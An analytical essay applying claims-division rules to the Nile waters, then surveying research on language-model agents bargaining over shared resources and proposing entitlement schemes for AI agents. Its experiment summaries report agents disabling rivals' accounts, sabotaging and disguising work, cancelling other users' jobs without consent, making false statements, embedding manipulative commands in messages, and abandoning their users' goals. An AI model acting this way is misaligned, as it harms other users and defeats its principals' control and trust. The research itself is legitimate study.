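Several researchers have treated river disputes as claims problems, in which the flow is the estate to be divided. The volumes that Egypt and Sudan agreed on in 1959 allow a simple test. The two countries set no formula for droughts and left a joint technical commission to devise a fair arrangement. Suppose a run of dry years leaves them 54 billion cubic metres to share instead of 74.

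| Rule | Egypt | Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 40.5 | 13.5 |
| Constrained equal awards | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Constrained equal losses | 45.5 | 8.5 |
| Contested garment | 44.75 | 9.25 |

Egypt does best under equal losses and Sudan under equal awards. The two rules differ by 10 billion cubic metres, more than half of Sudan's allocation, so even two allies with undisputed claims can disagree over a large amount of water.

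These rules ignore the direction of the river's flow. A country can't use water that enters the river downstream of it, and the country furthest upstream can take its share before anyone else. In 2012, the economists Erik Ansink and Hans-Peter Weikard built this order into a method called sequential sharing. The country furthest upstream first divides the water available there with all the downstream countries, which are treated as one claimant. Their joint claim is what they need beyond the water that enters the river in their own territory. The remaining water flows to the next country, which repeats the procedure with those further down. Each step has only two claimants, so any of the standard rules can be used to divide the water.

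To apply this to the Nile, one needs a claim for Ethiopia. Ethiopia's public case rests on a principle of equitable use, with no agreed volume attached, so suppose that it claimed 16 billion. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all 74 billion flowed through Ethiopia, then Sudan, then Egypt. (In reality, much of the White Nile's water comes from other countries.)

| Rule | Ethiopia | Sudan | Egypt |
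|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 agreement, no upstream share | 0 | 18.5 | 55.5 |
| Proportional | 13.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Constrained equal awards | 16 | 18.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained equal losses | 10.7 | 13.2 | 50.2 |
| Equal losses, shared sequentially | 8 | 14.5 | 51.5 |
| Ethiopia's claim in full, deducted as in 1959 | 16 | 10.5 | 47.5 |

Sequential sharing does not change the proportional division here, but under equal losses it reduces Ethiopia's share by 2.7 billion. Ethiopia bears half of the shortage instead of a third because the method automatically merges Sudan and Egypt into one claimant.

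The last row shows why Sudan might resist upstream claims even more strongly than Egypt does. Both would give up 8 billion, but that is 43 percent of Sudan's allocation and only 14 percent of Egypt's.

Hojjat Mianabadi and colleagues studied the Euphrates, which flows from Turkey through Syria to Iraq. In 2014 they proposed a bankruptcy rule based on both how much water each country contributes and how much it claims. This helps Turkey, where most of the river's water rises, and would help Ethiopia on the Nile. The Helsinki Rules also list each state's contribution among the relevant factors. But a country's rainfall is an accident of geography, and such a rule would give Egypt, which has almost no other water, little or no credit for needing the river most.

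The results of all these calculations depend on the claims used. If Ethiopia doubled its claim to 32 billion, it would gain between 8 and 11.8 billion under the four bankruptcy calculations in the table. It would gain even under equal awards, because its original claim of 16 billion is less than an equal share. A formula is unlikely to settle the dispute while the countries have yet to agree on whether Ethiopia has a claim to a specific volume, let alone how large that claim is.

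### Have states built up their claims?

Governments have understood that use can create rights. In 1959, Egypt and Sudan based their acquired rights on the water they were using when they signed their agreement, so existing irrigation gave a country a stronger claim than irrigation planned for later. They also took care that temporary use would not become permanent. Sudan agreed in principle to lend Egypt up to 1.5 billion cubic metres a year from its own allocation, but Egypt had to stop using the loan by November 1977. Without that deadline, Egypt could have cited farms that relied on the borrowed water as a reason to keep it.

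Similarly, if one country went ahead with a project to save water before the other needed its share, the other could reserve that share by submitting a dated programme of future use. This is close to the reservation that the Helsinki Rules reject. Its advantage is that neither country has to hurry to use water just to protect its right.

Governments also state their needs selectively. In the 1929 notes, Egypt accepted more irrigation in Sudan only so far as it did not infringe Egypt's historical rights or its future needs for "agricultural extension". Egypt was therefore claiming water it did not yet use.

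In November 2026, Sewilam said that Egypt receives only about 2.7 percent of the Nile Basin's water resources, which he put at two trillion cubic metres. Egypt's 55.5 billion cubic metres is a small part of that total, but it is 66 percent of the average flow at Aswan used in the 1959 agreement. He also pointed to Ethiopia's rainfall, groundwater, sun and wind as alternatives to large dams. That argument is relevant under Article 6, and it shows that a state can improve its position by making the other side's need look smaller as well as by making its own look larger.

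The dam could now strengthen Ethiopia's own claim to the water. Under the Helsinki Rules, it would count as an existing use from 2011, except where it conflicts with earlier reasonable uses downstream. Ethiopia plans three more dams on the Blue Nile, according to Ncube. Egypt has objected to Ethiopia's plans for further development, and El-Sisi's remark about a fait accompli suggests that Egypt expects finished dams to be hard to reverse.

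None of this proves that any government built a project mainly to strengthen its claim. Egypt needed food and Ethiopia needs electricity, so both would have had reason to build even if past use had no legal weight. Better evidence would be a project that made no economic sense except as a way to strengthen a claim, or internal documents in which officials gave that as their reason for building.

### Claims, power and geography

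The Nile dispute shows that a state can press a claim for decades without the other side accepting it. The claim's effect on the division of the water is much harder to measure. Egypt had the largest established use and two written agreements, and Britain controlled much of the upper basin for a long time. Upstream countries also had less money for large dams. Any of these could explain why Egypt kept most of the water through the twentieth century.

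The more recent period has the same difficulty, because Ethiopia gained the means to build a large dam while international lawyers and its neighbours were turning towards equitable use. Egypt's claim did not stop Ethiopia from completing the dam without the agreement Egypt demanded, but it may have influenced the design. Ethiopia built a dam for power instead of a large irrigation scheme, which would have consumed much more water. It may have done so partly to avoid a worse conflict, or simply because the site suited hydropower.

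In *The case for reconciling water principles with treaty practices*, Abegaz argues that the disagreement is ultimately about power and legality, not hydrology. He recommends that Ethiopia draft its own treaty and that every basin state accept that water allocation is open to negotiation. The agreement would then come in phases, protecting "vital existing uses" while allowing more development upstream. Protecting only vital uses would separate the water that people cannot do without from the rest of the 1959 volumes. Egypt would still have to accept that some of its present use would not be protected.

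Sudan signed the 1959 agreement and still defends it, while Ethiopia did neither. This contrast is poor evidence that consent makes a claim binding, because Sudan would have good reason to defend the agreement even if its signature meant nothing to it. The agreement gave Sudan more than four times the water it was using, and Sudan lies directly below Ethiopia's dam.

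## Tests of how AI agents negotiate over claims

Researchers can run the same negotiation between AI agents hundreds of times and change a single fact, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the Nile without the 1959 agreement. The agents in recent experiments are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, with written instructions about whom they represent. Most of the experiments concern prices, and only a few include anything like a prior claim.

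### First offers and asking prices

A first offer can affect the settlement even though it doesn't entitle anyone to anything. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o played both seller and buyer in simulated price negotiations. Prices were higher when the seller tried to anchor them, but in 32 of 50 cases examined closely, the buyer expressed more satisfaction than without the anchor.

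In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target price was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. The seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o, as the buyer, agreed to $2,400, about 85 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. When the buyer was OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it paid $1,950, or 41 percent of the way. o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases, so how strongly an opening offer anchors the price depends on the model.

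*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports lower deal prices for a camera when the initial price was $520 instead of $550, and lower prices again when the buyer made the first offer. In the supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the correlation between the first and final quantities was 0.911 when buyers opened, and weaker when sellers did. This correlation is poor evidence of anchoring, because buyers who need more will ask for more and end up with more even if the opening offer has no effect of its own.

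Many studies use invented traders, such as the synthetic consumers and businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, who each had a budget of $100. In the version of the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Nobody disputed who owned what, so the results show how agents bargain when entitlements are secure.

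In two parallel versions of the test, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku did and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral), so the fairness ratings did not reflect the disadvantage of having the weaker model.

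Sellers who told their AI agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of the instruction. The higher asking prices may have worked as anchors, or those sellers may have had better items.

Instructions mattered more in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). The 253 entrants wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while agents with dominant instructions got more when they made a deal.

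### A proportional split that both sides know

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closer to a claims problem. One agent represented self-driving cars and the other human drivers, and each demanded a share of the same road. If the demands added up to more than the whole road, the agents tried again, for up to five rounds, and each extra round reduced the value of the outcome by 10 percent. If they still disagreed after the last round, each side got a share in proportion to its number of vehicles.

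Suppose there are twice as many self-driving cars as human drivers. The fallback then gives the two sides 66.7 and 33.3 percent of the road, the same proportions as A and B's promises. Both agents know this and could avoid any loss by demanding exactly these shares in the first round. If they wait for the fallback, they get the same shares, but those shares are worth 34 percent less.

Even so, 330 of the 1,080 trials ended without agreement. Failure was more common when both agents had instructions to get as much road as possible. It was also more common when the two sides had equal numbers of vehicles, although an equal split would then seem the obvious choice. In every failed trial, at least one agent raised its demand straight after the other pressed or criticised it. This happened in only 2.7 percent of successful trials.

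The agents all ran on Gemma3-12B, a small model, and stronger models might do better. The proportional shares were also the disagreement point, and nobody told the agents that either side was entitled to its share, so the experiment can't separate respect for a claim from the effect of a fallback. It does suggest that agents can fail to agree on a division even when it is well known and reasonable.

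### Shared budgets, calendars and shopping carts

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents whose users compete for a shared resource. It compared teams of separate agents, one per user, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

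| Shared resource | Existing entitlements | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | None; any agent could cancel any job | 30% | 64% |
| Testing machines before a software release | First come, first served; leave others' tests alone | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar | Bookings, which urgent patients could displace | 71% | 84% |
| Group orders and trips | One user's special request | 44% | 88% |

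The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and any displaced patient got a new one. The last shows how often the group honoured the request.

The computing budget looks most like the machine-time case. In one scenario, four users wanted 72, 54, 72 and 90 million tokens (units of text that a model produces) from a budget of 100 million. The users needed these amounts but had not been promised them. A proportional division would have given the largest share to the user who wanted 90 million, even though that user was willing to wait until Friday.

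When no shares were recorded, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, so an agent that respects others' claims may have to give up some efficiency.

In the clinic, a booking gave a patient a limited claim to the slot. An agent could move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient, but had to offer the displaced patient a new slot, a phone call and an honest reason. Opus 5 seldom failed by taking too much from patients with bookings. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, 75 percent of the urgent patients who missed their deadline did so because Opus 5 booked them on a later day instead of moving a routine visit.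 Firmer instructions to use routine slots helped raise its success rate from 71 to 95 percent. The agents may have been respecting the bookings, or avoiding the extra confirmation the system required before they could cancel another desk's appointment.

Paliskara and colleagues also repeated the group orders and trips with house rules added to the agents' instructions. One rule was not to remove or swap another person's food without permission from that person's agent. The rules raised the share of requests that Opus 5 teams honoured from 44 to 58 percent. But the share of runs in which an agent made a harmful change to someone else's items fell only from 64.5 to 61.7 percent for Opus 5, compared with a fall from 63.9 to 48.2 percent for Sonnet 5.

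A technical check seems to have worked better. Paliskara and colleagues reran earlier failures with a check that blocked the final order until the ordering agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of reruns with the check and 46 percent without it.

In the software release scenario, ranking the claims helped. Teams achieved 97 percent of the best possible value when a team leader and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader announced at the start which change to drop. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the ranking but no leader. These tests had only about five runs per scenario.

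A ranking might help even if nobody thinks it fair, because it gives similar agents a reason to act differently from one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine copies of a model each chose between two options. With the model Sol, groups completed an average of 6.00 tasks without numbers, 5.12 when all nine agents saw the same number, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini also did best with different numbers, but Haiku made the same choice every time. No agent was entitled to anything because of its number, so a recorded promise could coordinate agents in the same way without making them feel obligated.

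### Conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a more hostile case. Three copies of a Claude model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. All three instructions were legitimate, and nothing in the setup ranked them.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long. The agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' work, and disguised their own code. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out.

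In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the programming languages, and the losers gave up the program. An agent working in Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself not to appear to choose the measure for that reason. A and B could argue about division rules in the same way, since each rule can be defended on principle and each favours one of them. The losers also abandoned what their users had asked for, so agents may reach agreements that their users would not accept.

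Another of Anthropic's experiments resembles the games of inflated claims. Agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, up to 30 per second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

### Threats and false claims

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues built 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in the company's directory.

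In early trials, some models never gave in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in as readily to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that pointless threats are rare in human writing, so a model that imitates such writing may treat any threat as some reason to give in.

The researchers had to add instructions to get a mixture of responses to real threats and more resistance to pointless ones. They then tried to make models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat against their user, which is what a surrogate goal requires. Further training worked much better than a simple instruction, and so did a procedure that first translated the threat to burn money into an ordinary threat. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, but the results suggest that neither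 giving in nor refusing is a fixed trait. None of the scenarios compares the same threat with and without a recorded entitlement, so they don't test whether one makes a model more resistant.

Agents also make false statements that could support a claim. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models invented outside options while bargaining, o4-mini most of all. In Paliskara and colleagues' tests with group orders and trips, 58 percent of Opus 5 runs and 53 percent of Sonnet 5 runs included a statement about a person that the agent's information did not support. Opus 5 judged all the runs, including its own, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones. Many of these statements may have been mistakes, but they would still mislead a rival's agent.

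Newer models are better at noticing lies. Anthropic gave an agent four sources of information, one of which lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' decision accuracy fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. The agents don't need to rely on this skill if they can look up a promise in the provider's records.

A record would not stop every kind of manipulation. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent of agents on opponents' ratings of the experience. A similar attack might make B accept less than its promise supports, even if no one disputes the promise.

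### What models call fair

A model's opinion about fairness may not predict how it bargains. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' divisions differed from those people prefer, and that the results changed when models chose from a menu instead of proposing a division. In *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent criticised an equal split of ten tokens because the offer was rude and unexplained, while an unequal split drew approval because its justification made sense. An agent could therefore make the same division seem fairer by presenting it more politely.

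Zhou and colleagues had each agent write a private note and a public message every round. The two expressed the same attitude only 44.5 percent of the time, but the private and public demands were often identical even when the tone differed. When the private note rejected the opponent's argument and the public message acknowledged it, the public demand was lower than the private one in only 39.5 percent of cases.

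### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have given AI agents valid claims that can't all be met and then varied only the claims. None seems to have asked agents with such claims to agree on a division rule, or tested a threat against a recorded entitlement. Gächter and Riedl's design, in which pairs bargain over a budget too small to cover their unequal claims, would be easy to adapt.

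Two agents would bargain over 100 hours of machine time and get nothing if they failed to agree. Each would have jobs to run, and its score would depend on the work it finished. The experimenters would compare four versions:

- Neither agent has a promise.
- The provider's records, which both can check, promise A 120 hours and B 60.
- The numbers 120 and 60 appear in the instructions only as reference numbers for jobs. If A still gets more, the cause is anchoring, not respect for a promise.
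- The promises are back, but one agent can disable the other's private machine if talks fail. A makes the threat in half the trials and B in the other half.

Repeating the second version with 60 hours would help identify which rule the agents follow, because the proportional and contested garment divisions are close together at 100 hours but further apart at 60.

Before bargaining, some agents would also say privately what a neutral arbitrator should decide. Comparing this answer with the agent's later demands would show how far its stated view of fairness affects its conduct. Comparing these agents with those that did not answer the question would show whether answering it changes how they bargain.

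Even if A received about 67 hours, the agents might only be imitating the many people who consider proportional division fair. The experimenters could test whether the behaviour lasts by training the agents over thousands of negotiations to win as many hours as possible, then repeating all four versions with unfamiliar partners. Training might remove any respect for promises that the agents had learned from human writing, or preserve it if agents that ignored promises kept meeting partners that refused to deal with them.

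## Setting entitlements among AI agents before disputes

The experiment proposed above takes the recorded promises for granted. Outside an experiment, somebody has to arrange them before the outage. A promise can anchor a settlement between AI agents only if it comes with:

- an identifiable holder, so the provider knows whose 120 hours they are and whether two claimants are really one
- a defined object, such as hours on particular machines in a particular month
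- a record that both agents can check and neither can change
- recognition by the other agents, so that B treats A's promise as a limit on what B may take
- a rule for shortages, because 100 hours can't cover promises of 180
- a rule for updating, for when agents join, leave or no longer need their hours
- enforcement, so that ignoring the promise costs more than it brings

Providers keep usage logs anyway, so the record is the easy part. Identity is much harder.

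### Who holds the claim

An AI agent can copy itself, work as a swarm and disappear when its task ends. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two problems this creates for the law. The problem of "thin" identity is connecting each action to a responsible human. The problem of "thick" identity is telling AI agents apart by their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved.

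The paper illustrates thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If courts always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will transfer her property to Betty and then gladly take the blame. A provider that fines agent A for a false claim has the same problem if A can first move its hours to a copy of itself.

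Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its AI managers would hold a cryptographic key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would list the owners and the keys, so anyone could check an agent's authority almost instantly. The 120 hours would then belong to the A-corp, however many copies worked for it, and a new copy would have no hours unless the managers gave it some.

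Arbel and colleagues also expect each A-corp to develop coherent goals, because managers will share control only with AIs they trust, and badly run A-corps will run out of money. Nobody has tested this prediction, which comes from economic theory. That may change soon, because Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill in May 2026 for "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026).

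Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but they act through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. Promises of machine time probably don't require a new legal person, since the owners of A and B could hold them and authorise their agents to use them.

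Someone still has to decide how many claimants there are, because a technical description of the agents doesn't settle this. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) simulated 16 providers, 16 exact copies of their planning software and 8 customers under three sets of rules. The agents completed the same 64 tasks in the same way each time, but the number of economic participants depended on the rules. There were 40 when each copy counted as a new supplier, and also when copies became successors that shared their original's duties. When the original owners licensed the copies, there were 24, plus 64 temporary workers without accounts. If the provider gave every participant an equal share, A could therefore gain hours by copying itself under some of these rules but not others.

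Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe tools for keeping track of agents. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, an agent ID identifies one running instance, and certification provides assurance about an agent's properties. The link to an owner need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could tell the provider that two claimants share an owner without naming the owner. Certificates can be misleading, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TrustARC were less trustworthy than websites without one.

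These tools work only for agents that use them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents running on their owners' computers have no obvious party to issue them identities, and that an agent without an identity can break a deal and return as someone else. The provider can refuse such agents any hours, but this won't stop them from making anonymous threats.

### Five ways to assign the hours

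The table compares five methods. A principal is the person or organisation an agent works for.

| Method | Rush to claim | False or multiplied identities | Unequal starting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Little | If B appears as two agents, its share rises from 50 hours to 66.7 | Equal hours, though abler agents do more with them |
| Budgets set by principals | Little, if the budgets are fixed | Copies share one budget | Richer principals can set larger budgets |
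| First registration | Severe | A limit per agent invites extra identities | Favours the fastest agents |
| Auction with equal budgets | Little | Each extra identity brings an extra budget | Favours better bidders |
| Recorded contracts | Moderate, because agents may stockpile promises | No gain from splitting under proportional division | Favours agents that can pay |

Budgets work best when A and B have the same principal. A company that runs both can give A 120 hours and B 60, which leaves the agents nothing to negotiate. If A and B work for different companies, each company would like its own agent to have more hours. Budgets then limit the agents' claims only if each company has to pay for its agent's budget.

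First registration does worst because AI agents could claim every available hour within seconds. The drafters of the Helsinki Rules worried about a "use race" even between states, which take years to build a dam. The provider could remove the advantage of speed by collecting requests for a day and then drawing lots, but an agent with ten identities would then have ten entries in the draw.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest an auction for shared resources such as computing power. Each user would start with the same amount of a special currency for their agent to spend. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose "envy test" requires that, after the auction, nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

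Suppose 40 of the 100 hours come before a deadline that matters only to A. A values each of these three times as much as a later hour, while B values all hours equally. Each agent has 100 credits. If early hours cost 2.5 credits each and later ones 1.67, A buys the 40 early hours and B buys the 60 later ones. Neither would swap its hours for the other's. Splitting each kind equally would be worse for both, because A values 20 early and 30 later hours less than 40 early ones, and B would get only 50 hours.

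Agents with equal budgets can still differ in bidding skill, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may do better. The auction also depends on each user getting only one budget. A cryptographic identifier can show that the same agent has returned, but not that two identifiers belong to different people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore discuss proof of personhood, such as an iris scan that confirms someone has not registered before. Such proof suits a scheme that gives every human a share, but it doesn't help with companies, since one person can create many of them.

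An auction held after the outage would ignore the promises of 120 and 60 hours, so recorded contracts better protect an agent that has arranged its work around a promise. Having to pay compensation for undelivered hours would also give the provider a reason not to promise too many.

### From the promises to the outage

Suppose the provider records the two promises in January and the outage comes in March. The table shows how decisions made in January would affect the dispute.

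| Decision in January | What happens in March |
|---|---|
| The provider only records the promises | The agents agree on the claims but can still argue over any division from 50–50 to 80–20 |
| Both agents accept proportional division | A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3, but they may have argued about the rule in January |
| The provider promises two thirds and one third of the available hours | The division is the same, and no shortage rule is needed, but the agents may have argued about the fractions |
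| The agents agree to divide any shortage "fairly" | The whole dispute remains |
| The provider keeps the right to decide | The agents try to influence the provider |

If the agents are promised fractions of the supply, their claims can never exceed it. But neither agent then has a definite number of hours to plan around, so the agents bear the risk of an outage instead of the provider.

An agreement to be "fair" is risky even between cooperative agents. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, trained agents separately and then paired them in games with several reasonable outcomes. In one game, the players could get 4 and 1, or 2 and 2, but got nothing if they chose different outcomes. The first has the higher total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them gives the highest Nash product. Agents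 did much worse when they had been trained to favour different ideas of fairness.

Stastny and colleagues then built more flexible agents, each with a list of acceptable norms. An agent switched norms if its partner seemed to be following a different one, and coordination in this game failed only when the two lists did not overlap. But a partner can exploit this flexibility. If A accepts only equal losses, while B accepts either equal losses or proportional division, they will settle on equal losses, and B gets 20 hours instead of 33.3. An agent that expects such partners has a reason to shorten its own list, which makes disagreement more likely. Neither agent has to guess how flexible to be in March if both accept one rule in January.

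### Making the promise count

Even a rule that everyone accepts needs enforcement. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents running on GPT and DeepSeek models lent one another resources and promised access to scarce opportunities, and some traded votes for access. When the agents could elect one agent to allocate access, and the system carried out that agent's decisions, allocation failed less often and fewer agents went without access for long periods. Economic differences between the agents also grew. An official whose decisions are enforced may therefore be better at preventing deadlock than at keeping shares equal.

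The provider's scheduling software can largely enforce an agreement about machine time, because it can give A 66.7 hours without B's cooperation. Chan and colleagues discuss similar commitment devices, including escrow and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically). Smart contracts need a reliable digital source of facts, which is a problem for an agreement about the condition of a building but not for one about computer time. Chan and colleagues also suggest letting a third party reverse a deal if one agent manipulated the other with hidden instructions. This could protect B if another agent manipulated it into giving up its hours.

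The scheduler can't protect the agents' private machines. Salib and Goldstein (2026) address a similar gap in the law in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, arguing that future AI systems with goals of their own should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage. They say contract rights alone would not be enough, because if humans could destroy an AI at will, the humans' offers "would resemble threats much more than bargains". Similarly, a recorded promise of 120 hours does little for A if B may disable A's machine without penalty. The rules need to protect both the promise and what each agent has outside the deal.

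Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with conflict between humans and AIs, and they base their case on the value of repeated trade. In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 units and ends the game, while each honest trade gives both sides 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from attacking. They leave out discounting, saying that it would generally just raise the number of trades required. But if each trade counts for 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total from trading never exceeds 5,000. The argument is therefore much stronger for parties that trade often and expect to keep trading for a long time.

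They also reject some rights. AIs should not be free to copy themselves without oversight, because they could quickly outnumber humans. Unlimited copying would also make any equal share per agent meaningless.

### Threats over the entitlements themselves

One objection is that agents who would use threats to get more hours will also use them to get better entitlements. In January, B could threaten A's private machine unless A accepts constrained equal awards as the shortage rule. If A gives in, B gets 50 hours in March instead of 33.3. The entitlement then protects an advantage that B won by a threat, and makes it look legitimate. If the agents first adopt a rule against such threats, they can threaten one another over that rule, and so on.

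The timing of an agreement can still matter, even though the objection is right that an earlier agreement can't remove power from the negotiation. If there is only a 10 percent chance of an outage, B's threat in January is worth 1.7 hours on average instead of 16.7, so a threat that takes a lot of resources to prepare may no longer be worthwhile. The reverse holds for entitlements that last. If the same rule applied for 100 months, with a 10 percent chance of an outage in each, B would stand to gain 167 hours on average and would have a much stronger reason to fight over the rule.

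One reply is that the agents should choose the rules before anyone knows who will be strong or who will hold the larger promise, behind what the philosopher John Rawls called a "veil of ignorance". If A and B each have an even chance of holding either promise, neither has a self-interested reason to favour the larger one. They may then agree on a rule, but their choice depends on how a shortage affects them. If only the hours received matter, and each extra hour is worth less than the last, both would choose equal awards, which ignores the difference between the promises. If the harm grows with the square of the missing hours, perhaps because each agent has made commitments based on its promise, both would choose equal losses, which favours the agent with the larger promise.

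Choosing a rule behind a veil of ignorance works best for agents that are alike, such as copies of one model that have not yet received their tasks. An agent built on a much stronger model probably knows that it is, so the veil doesn't hide its advantage. The veil also only helps agents choose a rule. Once they learn their positions, the one that did badly has a reason to break the agreement.

Another reply is that some rules hold because each agent expects the others to follow them. Suppose the record assigns a ten-hour slot to A. If both agents insist on using it, they sabotage each other and each loses 20 hours. B therefore does better by giving way if it expects A to insist, and A does better by insisting if it expects B to give way. The economist Robert Sugden argued that conventions about property can arise and persist this way without anyone designing them. Thomas Schelling had earlier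 shown that people often coordinate on whatever solution stands out, which he called a focal point. A public record of promises could be one. As Stastny and colleagues note, games have natural focal points when the players' positions are identical, but may not when they are unequal.

Such a convention can be stable without being fair. Giving the slot to the agent *without* a promise would also be stable if everyone expected it. Stability also depends on the agents losing a lot of time in a conflict. If B could win the fight and lose only 2 hours, it would gain a net 8 hours by ignoring the record.

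In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent. If one side had a 75 percent chance of winning, it would demand at least 60 percent, while the other would settle for 20. In both cases, the balance of power determines the least each side would accept but leaves 20 percent of the resources open, and a recognised entitlement could decide who gets them. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that law could help both sides expect peace even if it couldn't change what either would gain from an attack.

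The third reply is to let humans assign the entitlements. B gains nothing by threatening A if a company or court sets the shares and ignores the threat. This is the most practical reply while agents act for human principals, and it needs no agreement between the agents. It fails if the agents can mislead or pressure the people in charge, or if those people disagree. Two companies that buy machine time in the same country are better placed than the Nile states, because a judge can enforce a contract against either company.

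### When a fixed entitlement becomes a bad one

The same stability that discourages threats also preserves a bad starting point. If A got its larger promise because its owner was richer or registered first, each outage repeats that advantage. A may use the extra hours to earn money and buy more promises. A newcomer, C, gets nothing under any rule that divides all the hours among existing claims. The provider could reserve a tenth of the supply for newcomers, which would leave A with 60 hours and B with 30 in March.

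Needs also change. By March, A may have finished most of its work while B has an urgent job. If the agents can trade hours, B can get some of A's share, and both benefit. But B must have something to offer in return, even for hours that A may not need. An emergency rule could give urgent jobs priority with nothing given in return, but agents would then have a reason to call their jobs urgent. A precise list of emergencies would make this harder than a general exception would, but it would miss cases that nobody foresaw.

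Expiry dates may be the best compromise. If promises last three months, an unfair allocation does limited damage and agents have less to gain by fighting over it. But they also have less security and would have to negotiate more often. Automatic renewal would restore that security, but it would also make a temporary advantage permanent. The provider could instead let existing holders keep most of their hours at each renewal and auction the rest. A and B would know roughly how many hours to expect, and an agent that started with nothing could gradually build up a claim.
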